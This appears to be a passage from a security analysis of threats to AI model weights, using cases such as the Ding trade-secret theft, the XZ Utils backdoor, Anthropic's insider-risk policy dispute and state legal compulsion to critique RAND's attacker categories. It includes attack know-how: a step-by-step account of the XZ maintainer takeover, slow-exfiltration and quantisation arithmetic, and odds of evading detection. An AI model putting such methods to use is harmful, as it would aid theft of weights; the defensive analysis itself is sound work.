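In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. When an investigator questioned him by video, Ding denied planning to leave, signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and did not mention his earlier uploads. The investigator closed the case. About three weeks later somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

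A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, a group of five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

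Chhabria's reasons matter for how defenders classify attackers. After the verdict, an FBI official described Ding as stealing "on behalf of China's government", in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Chhabria saw no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A defender who sorted attackers by sponsor would have had to move Ding from a state category to a private one in August 2026, even though his access and method had not changed.

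The Ding case is good evidence about secrets that an employee can read a page at a time, but only indirect evidence about weights. Ding did not take weights, and his method would have suited them badly. Even at a generous one megabyte a page, the 14,000 pages he took would total 14 gigabytes. A one-terabyte weight file would be about 70 times as large, far too big to paste into a notes app. A cap on outgoing data that made stealing weights very slow might never have affected him. The value of what he took is also in doubt. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

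### Junior staff at intelligence agencies

Low-ranking insiders have caused some of intelligence agencies' largest losses, even though the agencies vet their staff, isolate their networks and search people at the door. Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He maintained computer networks, a job that came with a top-secret clearance. For more than a year he had shared classified intelligence in Discord chat groups, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed pages at home. Superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need for his work and told him to stop, but he kept his access. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

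Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency's site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large archive of secret documents in 2013. A committee of the US House of Representatives later put the number he removed at about 1.5 million. Snowden was a competent technician, so he is a poor example of an unskilled thief, but his skills were enough to take so much because he had worked as a systems administrator with broad access inside the network. A foreign agency trying to steal the same archive from outside would probably have needed the people, money and years that RAND assigns to OC5.

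The size of a weight file protects it only if somebody restricts or watches large transfers, including those by administrators. Teixeira, like Ding, took material that one person can copy by hand, but Snowden took material in bulk.

### Insiders nobody hears about

All five thefts became public because someone drew attention to them. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers and Teixeira posted material online, Snowden went to the press, and Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems on stage. An employee who sold one copy to one buyer and stayed in the job would not attract attention in these ways. Ding's case suggests that such a theft could go undetected for a long time, since Google found his main uploads only after an outsider's tip.

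Failed attempts are just as hard to count, because a company that stops an employee from copying a file has little reason to announce it. Outsiders also don't know how many people had similar access and took nothing. Without those numbers, they can't use the known cases to estimate how likely an insider is to steal, or to succeed after trying.

These cases also don't show whether a well-protected weight store would have stopped the thieves. None of the five faced a safeguard such as preventing any single account from exporting the weights. The cases prove that people with modest skill and good access can beat organisations with strong outer defences. This supports the claim that attributes vary separately, but doesn't establish how much of the total risk comes from such people.

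### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

So far, the insiders have been easy to recognise because each was an employee, a contractor or a customer who had received the files. A 2025 dispute about Anthropic's security promises centred on people whose status as insiders is much less clear.

Anthropic made these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security to model capability. At one step, the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws.

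On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees. In a footnote, it committed to mitigating "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access to them or can request temporary access.

This definition of "sophisticated" depends on access and doesn't mention skill. A novice who maintains the servers counts as a sophisticated insider, while a gifted hacker in the accounts department with no access to those systems counts as a basic one. Readers who take the word in its usual sense will wrongly assume that Anthropic still promises protection against an unskilled employee with access to the weights, when it has excluded that employee from the promise.

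Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy anyway. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of its own suppliers. It runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, under a deal announced the day he posted, Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a corporate espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract them without much difficulty.

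Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that Anthropic had extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment without exception. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with high-level executive support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Both answers can be true, but a customer who hears that the protections apply everywhere may not realise that they are not required to stop the cloud provider itself.

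Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the exclusion more fully. He defined an insider as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines insider threats similarly. Karnofsky argued that insiders form a natural group because they are hard to stop for similar reasons and because a company already has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. He also doubted that cloud providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners. For models at this level, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups.

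Habryka objected that almost nobody would read "insider" to include a competitor's executives. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to the weights. But the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data centre manager plausibly has. Karnofsky had been thinking of authorised access to the *weights themselves*, was not sure why the footnote used the other phrase, and said that the next version of the policy should be clearer.

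The choice of phrase determines which people Anthropic's promise covers. If access to the machines makes someone a sophisticated insider, the promise excludes a large number of people at three rival AI developers. If only permission to read the weights makes someone a sophisticated insider, the promise still covers most of those people, and keeping it depends on whether someone who controls the hardware can get at the weights without permission.

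The participants disagreed about that too. One participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The counterargument was that unlimited physical access to hardware has a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to do to withstand it. Nitro is good evidence that a lone technician could not reach the data, but weaker evidence that Amazon could not, because Amazon designs the hardware, controls the access logs and could give a team weeks alone with a machine.

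Habryka estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others in the discussion thread thought even that was far too high, given the criminal penalties and the damage to the company's reputation. Even if they are right, the exclusion also affects attackers who don't worry about those consequences. Another commenter pointed out that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, a promise to stop organised crime covers less than it appears to.

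### Where a cloud provider fits

A cloud provider that attacked its own customer would fit several of Anthropic's categories. It would be a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, but its executives might be sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope. It might also be one of the ten or so groups with state-level resources. Habryka doubted this because the provider would not need unknown software flaws, and because a list broad enough to include Amazon and Google would probably contain well over ten groups.

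It fits RAND's scale no better.

| Attribute | Cloud provider acting against a customer | Nearest RAND category |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Could spend $1 billion on one operation | OC5 |
| People | Thousands of engineers, but few trained in espionage | Between OC3 and OC5 |
| Access | Owns the machines and employs their guards | Beyond the insider in OC3 |
| Legal cover and interception powers | None | OC3 |
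| Willingness to risk exposure | Probably low | Not in the definitions |

The provider has more money and far better access than a typical OC4 operation by an intelligence agency, but the agency has legal cover, powers of interception, and staff whose job is to recruit spies. Neither is stronger in every respect, and which is more dangerous depends on the defender's choices. If Anthropic moved its weights to its own building, for example, the provider would lose most of its advantage, while the agency would lose much less.

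When the potential attacker is a cloud provider, RAND's advice to start from the nearest category and adapt could badly mislead a defender. A company that started from OC3 would picture an employee with a login and little expertise, and would underestimate a team of hardware engineers. If it started from OC5 instead, it might conclude that it could do nothing, even though storing the weights elsewhere would remove most of the threat.

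## Patience, persistence and the XZ Utils backdoor

RAND's categories give each attacker an amount of time, from several days to years, but attackers can use time in different ways. Patience is willingness to wait a long time for an operation to pay off, and persistence is willingness to keep trying after failed attempts. An employee who wants to steal weights may wait years for the right job but will probably get only one attempt, because a company will fire an employee it catches stealing. A criminal who sends a company deceptive emails every week is persistent, but may have no interest in a plan that takes longer than a month.

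Attackers altered the update files of AOMEI Backupper, a file backup program, for 5 to 10 minutes at a time, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026). Each alteration could infect only the computers that checked for updates in those minutes, so the attackers relied on repeating it several times. The short alterations don't show whether the attackers also waited a long time to get into the update servers.

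How long an intruder stays undetected is a separate measure, because it also depends on the defender. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, a delay that reflects Google's monitoring more than Ding's patience. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking spies who controlled hacked computers in 23 countries through public pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The spies gave orders for two years, but that does not necessarily show patience either, because they may have been collecting useful material from the first week. Sandia's time attribute is closest to patience because it covers only preparation.

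### How an attacker took over XZ Utils

The best-documented case of attacker patience is an attack on XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that XZ Utils was used by nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it without pay since 2009. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) estimates that about ten people were active in its chat channel.

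Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code). More patches followed, and Collin accepted several. Tan also worked on another project, libarchive, and replaced a function there with a variant that programmers had long considered less secure. Nobody noticed at the time, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024).

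In April 2022 a new participant, "Jigar Kumar", began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

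Cox thinks the two complainers were probably fake identities, since many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts, so the evidence for a coordinated group comes from how the accounts behaved.

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code without Collin's approval, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. In June 2023 another unknown contributor, "Hans Jansen", supplied a change that made the software slightly faster, and the backdoor later relied on it. In July Tan switched off the feature concerned in a set of automated tests that Google runs on free software, though either change could have been innocent.

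On 23 February 2024, Tan added the backdoor, disguised as test files for the compression software, and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The release package contained a script, absent from the public code, that built the backdoor into the finished program. On several versions of Linux, part of XZ loads whenever the machine runs SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then have run commands on those machines without logging in.

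After waiting more than two years, the attacker suddenly had little time left. On 29 February a developer, for unrelated reasons, proposed a change to another Linux component that would have cut the link between XZ and SSH and made the backdoor useless. The component's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. The backdoor was also causing errors in a tool that checks programs for memory faults. Tan released a repaired version on 9 March, and Tan and Jansen pressed Linux distributors to adopt the new releases. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the coming change to the other component had made the attacker hurry.

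Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed that SSH logins on his test machines were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to XZ, warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. Most of the Linux versions that included the backdoor were still pre-release, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it.

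The attacker had prepared for almost 28 months, and Freund found the backdoor 33 days after its release.

### What the operation cost

The attacker's costs are unknown, but the public record supports a rough estimate. Openwall's *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), a mailing-list discussion, includes a count of 690 changes under Tan's name in the project's history. If each took two to four hours, including related emails and reviews, the changes took about 1,400 to 2,800 hours. Designing and testing the backdoor might have taken one skilled programmer another six to twelve months, or 900 to 1,800 hours. The total is about 2,300 to 4,600 hours, or 1.3 to 2.5 years of full-time work. At $200,000 a year for pay and overheads, the operation would have cost roughly $250,000 to $500,000.

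These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) gives a lower count of just over 500 patches across several projects, which would reduce the maintenance hours by about a quarter. Many of the changes were also trivial. Przymus and Durieux found that Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code, probably with the help of automatic tools, and that only eight changes were malicious.

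The table compares the estimate with RAND's budgets, taking "several months" to mean three to six.

| | XZ Utils (estimate) | OC3, outside group | OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few, probably part-time | 10 | 100 |
| Calendar time | 29 months | Several months | A year |
| Labour in person-years | 1.3 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 100 |
| Money | $250,000 to $500,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million |

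An OC3 group could have paid for the XZ operation, and an OC4 team could have paid for it at least twenty times over. But the operation lasted 29 months, more than twice the one year allowed for OC4, and only OC5 allows for multiple years. This doesn't strictly contradict RAND, because an analyst could decide that a few people working for that long were comparable to 100 people working for one year.

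But that treats people and time as interchangeable, and for this attack they mostly weren't. Collin trusted Tan because of a long record of useful work, and 100 people could not have given one account a two-year record in two months. A larger team could have approached many projects at once, which would have improved its odds of getting into at least one, but it would not have gotten into XZ any sooner.

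The estimate leaves out any failed attempts. If the attacker tried ten projects and reached a release in only one, the total cost was nearer $2.5 million to $5 million, which is beyond OC3. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, Schneier (2024) thought this was unlikely to be the only such attempt. In April 2024 two open-source foundations warned that strangers had made similar approaches to JavaScript projects, though nobody has shown that the same people were responsible.

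The backdoor offered a foothold on machines running SSH, but a thief would still have had to find the model weights, read them and copy them out.

### Who could afford to wait

The case may show that a modest team can match a rich one by waiting. For most of the 28 months, Tan only had to be helpful, and much of the help took little skill. A commenter on LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024) guessed that the team had one star programmer and a few others working part-time, and thought a medium-sized criminal hacking company could have carried out the attack if there was a market for the result. The backdoor was also less polished than the planning. It slowed logins and triggered errors, and sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* described the execution as clumsy.

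Others think such patience is a sign of a salaried team, probably a state's. The estimated labour averages 18 to 36 hours a week over 126 weeks, and the work on XZ was unpaid. A criminal group would have had to support its members for over two years on the chance of one payoff, while quicker crimes were available. An intelligence agency pays its staff whether or not an operation succeeds. Schneier thought the operation's sophistication suggested a state, and another LWN commenter considered this level of coordination routine for intelligence agencies and unlikely for lone hackers. *Closing the Chain* (2025) identifies 35 attack techniques in the operation, although some were as simple as setting up fake accounts.

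Tan kept hours consistent with a job. Participants in the Openwall discussion found that the changes clustered in roughly a working day ending at about 17:00 UTC. Of the 690 changes, 676 carried the time zone of China and several of its neighbours, where 17:00 UTC is one in the morning. The other 14 carried time zones used in eastern Europe, where it is seven or eight in the evening. One participant pointed out that time zones are easier to fake than working hours. Finishing at one in the morning could also mean that somebody in Asia was working on XZ after a day job. The malicious changes came at unusual hours, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) suggested that a second programmer might have been involved.

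None of this identifies the attacker. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought the attack fitted a hacking group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a Chinese citizen, allegedly a senior official's son, had claimed responsibility in an online chat, but this remains unconfirmed. Research published in 2025 concentrated on method and detection. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), for example, examines whether contribution records could expose similar accounts. In July 2026 FOSS Force (2026), a news site about free software, still described the attacker's identity as unknown.

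A salaried team seems the more likely explanation, mainly because the attacker kept steady hours and went so long without income. A major power could have paid the salaries, but so could a small state or a company that sells access to other people's computers. If patience usually comes with a salary, it will tend to rise with state backing, which is a point in favour of ranked tiers. But the operation used no power that only a state has, and a defender who assumed that attackers with less than $1 million give up after a few months would have been wrong about it.

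### Counting repeated attempts

RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, so they leave out what an attacker gains by trying again.

Suppose each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that all n attempts fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is just over 50 percent for 14 attempts, about 64 percent for 20, and 99 percent for 90. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If such a power aimed 20 of them at one developer, at least one would probably succeed within the year, even if the defence had a 95 percent chance of stopping each.

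Reducing the chance per attempt helps a great deal. At 1 percent, 20 attempts succeed at least once only 18 percent of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the 5 percent may partly reflect the defender's uncertainty. For example, there may be a 20 percent chance that the company has a serious weakness, in which case each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, and an 80 percent chance that it has none and every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 5 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds cannot exceed 20 percent, however many the attacker makes.

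A failed attack may alert the company, which then closes the route and watches for further attempts. It may also show the attacker which defences are in place.

| Assumption (the first attempt always has a 5% chance) | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 64% |
| 20% chance of a serious weakness, otherwise none | 20% |
| Each failure halves the chance of the next attempt | 10% |
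| Each failure adds one percentage point to the next attempt | 96% |

A defender therefore needs to know how independent an attacker's attempts are, as well as how many there will be. Twenty deceptive emails to twenty employees may be close to independent if nobody reports them, but far from independent if the first recipient warns the rest. The discovery of the XZ backdoor also put maintainers of other open-source projects on guard, so even attempts on separate projects may not be fully independent.

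RAND does account for persistence in its recommended defences. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything in a system that an outsider can reach and try to misuse. Dowd means that someone who keeps looking will eventually find a flaw in a large attack surface, so RAND makes shrinking it the main theme of SL3. The advice is sound, but a defender still can't tell from an attacker's OC category how many attempts to expect.

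### Copying slowly

Patience matters most directly when a thief has reached the weights but can only send them out slowly, perhaps because the developer limits outgoing data. Copying S bytes at r bits per second takes 8S/r seconds, since a byte is eight bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, a 2-terabyte file (2 × 10¹² bytes) takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 19 days, and at 0.1 megabits per second it takes about five years.

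Money does little to shorten this if the limit covers the whole building, but skill might help. A thief who could run programs where the weights are stored could first reduce the number of bits used for each weight, as in the Mistral leak. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would cut the 185 days to 46, though the model would lose some quality.

The thief also has to stay undetected throughout the copying. If the defender has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing it each day, the thief has a 16 percent chance of going unnoticed for 185 days. At 0.1 percent a day, the chance is 83 percent. A slow channel is therefore enough to stop impatient thieves, but stopping patient ones also requires monitoring.

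### Whether a stolen model is worth the wait

Developers replace their leading models often, so a thief who takes six months to copy one may end up with an outdated model. A copy that arrives after 185 days has lost about 30 percent of its value to the thief if that value halves every year, and about half if it halves every six months. The developer might also delete or move the file before the copy is complete, and part of a weight file is usually of little use.

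How quickly a model loses value to a thief depends on what the thief wants. A rival company wants a model better than those it can already build or buy, so it loses most from delay. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough for that, and newer models don't make the stolen one less helpful. Even for that person, the theft is pointless once an equally capable model is free to download.

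Waiting before the theft is different, because an attacker who spent 28 months gaining a foothold, as Tan did, could take whichever model was newest at the end. Rapid AI progress would then make patience more rewarding, if the foothold survived. It might not, because AI companies keep rebuilding their systems. Tan's foothold nearly failed because of one change to somebody else's software.

An intruder who stays for a long time can also steal more than the weights of one model. RAND observed in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights that the know-how behind AI models is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An intruder could collect it for months while waiting for a large file to copy, and much of it would also apply to the next model.

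## Legal compulsion and physical force

Legal reach is the power to compel people or firms by law within a jurisdiction. A government that can order a data centre to give it access does not need to spend two years winning a programmer's trust, as the XZ attacker did. Physical reach is the ability to get at buildings, machines or people in person, by entry, seizure or force. Both are separate from hacking skill, since an official with a warrant or a burglar with a crowbar can reach a server without knowing how to read anything on it.

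Legal compulsion and physical force depend on location far more than skill does. A hacker who works over the internet is about as good against a company in Virginia as against one in Singapore, but an order from a Chinese ministry binds an office in Shanghai and has little force in Virginia. A state's legal reach therefore needs a separate grade for each place that matters to the target: where the machines are, where the people who can unlock them live, where those people's families live, and where the company has property or customers it depends on.

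RAND's categories do not cover legal compulsion. The "legal cover" in OC4 and OC5 presumably means that a state shields its own operatives from prosecution. That protection does not let them give orders to a company in another country.

### How a legal order works

How useful a legal order is to someone seeking weights depends on who can issue it, who must obey it, what it can demand, and whether the recipient may object to it or disclose it. The table compares four powers.

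| Power | Who issues it | Who receives it | What it can demand | Secrecy | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence bodies | Organisations and citizens; some provisions cover any individual | Help, entry, files, use of buildings and equipment | Recipients must protect intelligence secrets | Complaints about abuse; no stated right to refuse |
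| US: warrant under the CLOUD Act | A judge, at investigators' request | Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | Customers' data that the company controls, in any country | A court can forbid the company to tell the customer | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| US: directive under FISA Section 702 | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence | Communications providers and some firms with access to their equipment | Information, facilities or help for collecting foreigners' communications | Secret | Petition to a special court |
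| UK: technical capability notice | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Communications companies, including foreign ones | The ability to carry out warrants, including by removing the company's own encryption | The company needs permission to reveal it | Ask for a review; go to a tribunal |

None of these powers was written with model weights in mind, and no public case shows a government using one to take them.

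### China's National Intelligence Law

China's power to compel help is the broadest on paper. Foreign critics usually cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which provides that organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (translated by Tanner, 2017, in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 allows intelligence bodies to require that help.

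Articles 16 and 17 are less famous but would be more useful to a thief of weights. Under Article 16, intelligence officers with the right documents may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files. Under Article 17, they may requisition buildings and communications equipment and, if necessary, install their own equipment, paying compensation for any losses. An officer who can enter a server hall and install a device there has most of what a physical intruder wants.

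The law also requires intelligence officers to act lawfully, respect people's rights and keep trade secrets confidential, and it allows anyone to report an officer who abuses these powers. A person who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

Critics worry about gaps in the law. Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, points out that it does not define "intelligence" or distinguish obstruction from a failure to help. It also gives nobody an explicit right to refuse and has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. American companies, by contrast, have repeatedly gone to court over intelligence demands. Tanner also notes that earlier Chinese laws had already granted many of the powers of entry and seizure, and that the drafters removed an explicit mention of "enterprises" from the list of those who must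 assist.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 that critics read too much into Article 7. He thought it far from clear that the article was meant to make people gather or share information, and it has no penalty of its own. But he thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist whatever the law required. If so, a defender should grade China's legal reach by what happens to people there who refuse, and the wording of Article 7 is only weak evidence of that.

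The law's reach outside China is also disputed. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019), working from an English version, concluded that it could cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. In 2018, Huawei submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that the company's subsidiaries and employees abroad were outside the law's territorial scope. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, adds that several related Chinese security laws apply to some situations outside the country.

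Even if the broader reading is right, China still has to enforce the order. It can detain an employee in Shanghai, and US counterintelligence officials have warned that its laws could compel Chinese nationals who work there for American firms, according to the South China Morning Post. It can't detain an engineer in California, but it could threaten the engineer's parents if they live in China, so where the parents live is a better indicator of this danger than the engineer's citizenship.

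### American and British powers

US law can compel a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In 2013 investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that such a warrant did not cover data held outside the United States. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it.

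Investigators generally still need a judge to find probable cause that a customer's files contain evidence of a crime before they can get the contents, so the Act does not give the US government the unlimited access to data on American clouds that some European customers fear. The Act also doesn't oblige a company to be able to decrypt the files. A warrant could plausibly reach a foreign developer's weights on an American company's servers in Dublin, but only as evidence in a criminal case. If only the developer held the key, investigators would receive a file they could not use.

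Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is used for intelligence rather than criminal investigation. A special court approves the rules for a year of collection, but not each target. Targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad, so an agency cannot use Section 702 to target an American developer for its weights, though a foreign developer that rents American servers is more exposed.

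In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The *New York Times* reported that the change followed a secret court dispute over a data centre company. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden feared that the new wording could be used to force landlords, cleaners and security guards to help with surveillance. The text excludes homes, hotels and restaurants, among others, but not ordinary commercial landlords. The Justice Department promised to apply it narrowly. The 2024 version was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

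Britain's dispute with Apple shows how a state can pressure a company whose engineers and servers are mostly elsewhere. In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice. According to the *Washington Post*, the notice required Apple to provide a way to read the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. The law barred Apple from confirming that the notice existed. In February Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. It also challenged the government before a tribunal, which in April refused to keep the existence of the case secret.

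In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users. Apple was still withholding the feature in Britain.

Britain could press Apple because Apple wanted to keep its British customers. Britain had less power over Apple's users elsewhere, partly because another government objected. An AI developer with few customers in a country, and no staff or machines there, could leave more easily than it could comply.

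### Entry, seizure and threats

Physical techniques differ in whether the victim notices them. RAND describes thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and attached devices that recorded what staff typed. Since the bank kept working normally, its employees would keep entering passwords. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop such an intruder, who can plant a device and wait for an authorised person to unlock the data. One such device, a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip, costs about $180.

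States can gain physical access to places where they have no legal authority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2004, during negotiations over oil, Australian agents posing as aid workers renovated government offices in East Timor and hid microphones in the cabinet room. Australia had no legal power to make the cabinet reveal its negotiating position.

Legal compulsion and physical force go together at borders. RAND cites Sidd Bikkannavar, a NASA employee whom US border officers pressed to let them search his work phone when he returned from Chile. American officials also believed that somebody had copied the contents of US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during a trip to China in 2007. A traveller's laptop is unlikely to hold a leading model's weights, but it may hold passwords that give access to them. Equipment shipped across borders is also exposed. Brass-Gershovich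 and colleagues cite reports that the National Security Agency intercepted network devices on their way to Syria, implanted malicious software and sent them on.

Open force gets an attacker to the machines quickly, but it also alerts the company. According to RAND, robbers in Chicago incapacitated a data centre's guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. They didn't need a state's resources or, judging by RAND's account, any ability to read the disks. If a company encrypts its weights and keeps the key elsewhere, thieves who unplug and remove a server may get only scrambled data. Specialists can sometimes recover keys by freezing the memory chips before their contents fade, but RAND thinks probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop this expertise.

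Military takeover is the most extreme technique on RAND's list. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. The *New York Times* reported that the soldiers ordered technicians to switch off the internet, and that they cut some wires themselves without knowing what the wires did. They had almost complete physical access and very little technical skill. They had come to cut communications, so the case doesn't show that they could have copied a protected file.

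An attacker may find it easier to threaten someone who already knows how to get the file. States can jail people or their relatives, and Russia has been accused of threatening to kill Ukrainian intelligence officers' families unless the officers spied for it. But RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them. The ability to threaten people physically therefore doesn't rise consistently with an attacker's rank.

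The ranking is also least certain here. RAND's experts largely agreed on how feasible conventional hacking techniques are, but their answers varied widely on physical access and human intelligence, a category that includes extortion as well as bribery.

### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

There is little public data on violence against people who guard model weights. The nearest parallel is cryptocurrency, where anyone who learns a secret key can spend the money it controls. Good encryption protects the key from hackers but gives criminals a reason to attack the key's owner.

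The security firm CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, 19 of them in France. The total was 75 percent higher than in 2024. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom before police freed him. In May other attackers tried to abduct the daughter of a cryptocurrency executive on a Paris street. Criminal gangs found these people and their families without state backing.

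These counts include only confirmed public cases, so they miss victims who stayed silent, and part of the increase may reflect better reporting. The average owner's risk is tiny because hundreds of millions of people own some cryptocurrency, but criminals choose targets who look rich.

Weights are harder to extort than cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency holder under threat can often transfer a fortune within minutes, and the thief can spend it at once. An AI company's employee may need a colleague's approval and many hours to copy the weights, and the thief then needs a buyer or expensive computers to run them. The cryptocurrency cases are good evidence that ordinary criminals will use violence to get past strong encryption, but weak evidence of how often anyone will try it for weights.

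### Strikes on data centres in 2026

In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The company described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

These attacks show an ability to destroy. A drone strike on a server hall doesn't give the attacker a copy of the weights, and it may destroy the only machines in the area that held them. That could suit a state that wants to deprive a rival of a model, but a thief needs intact data and access to it.

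A strike might still help a thief indirectly, because the operator may evacuate guards, let in unfamiliar repair crews, or rush copies of important files to sites with weaker protection. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests this happened. A profile should grade the ability to destroy a building separately from the ability to enter it and work there undisturbed, because a state with long-range drones may have only the first.

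### A company's own government

In most of its analysis of states, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly. It cautions that companies will have "a significantly harder time" if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. RAND does not name any such countries or define a separate category or security level for companies in them.

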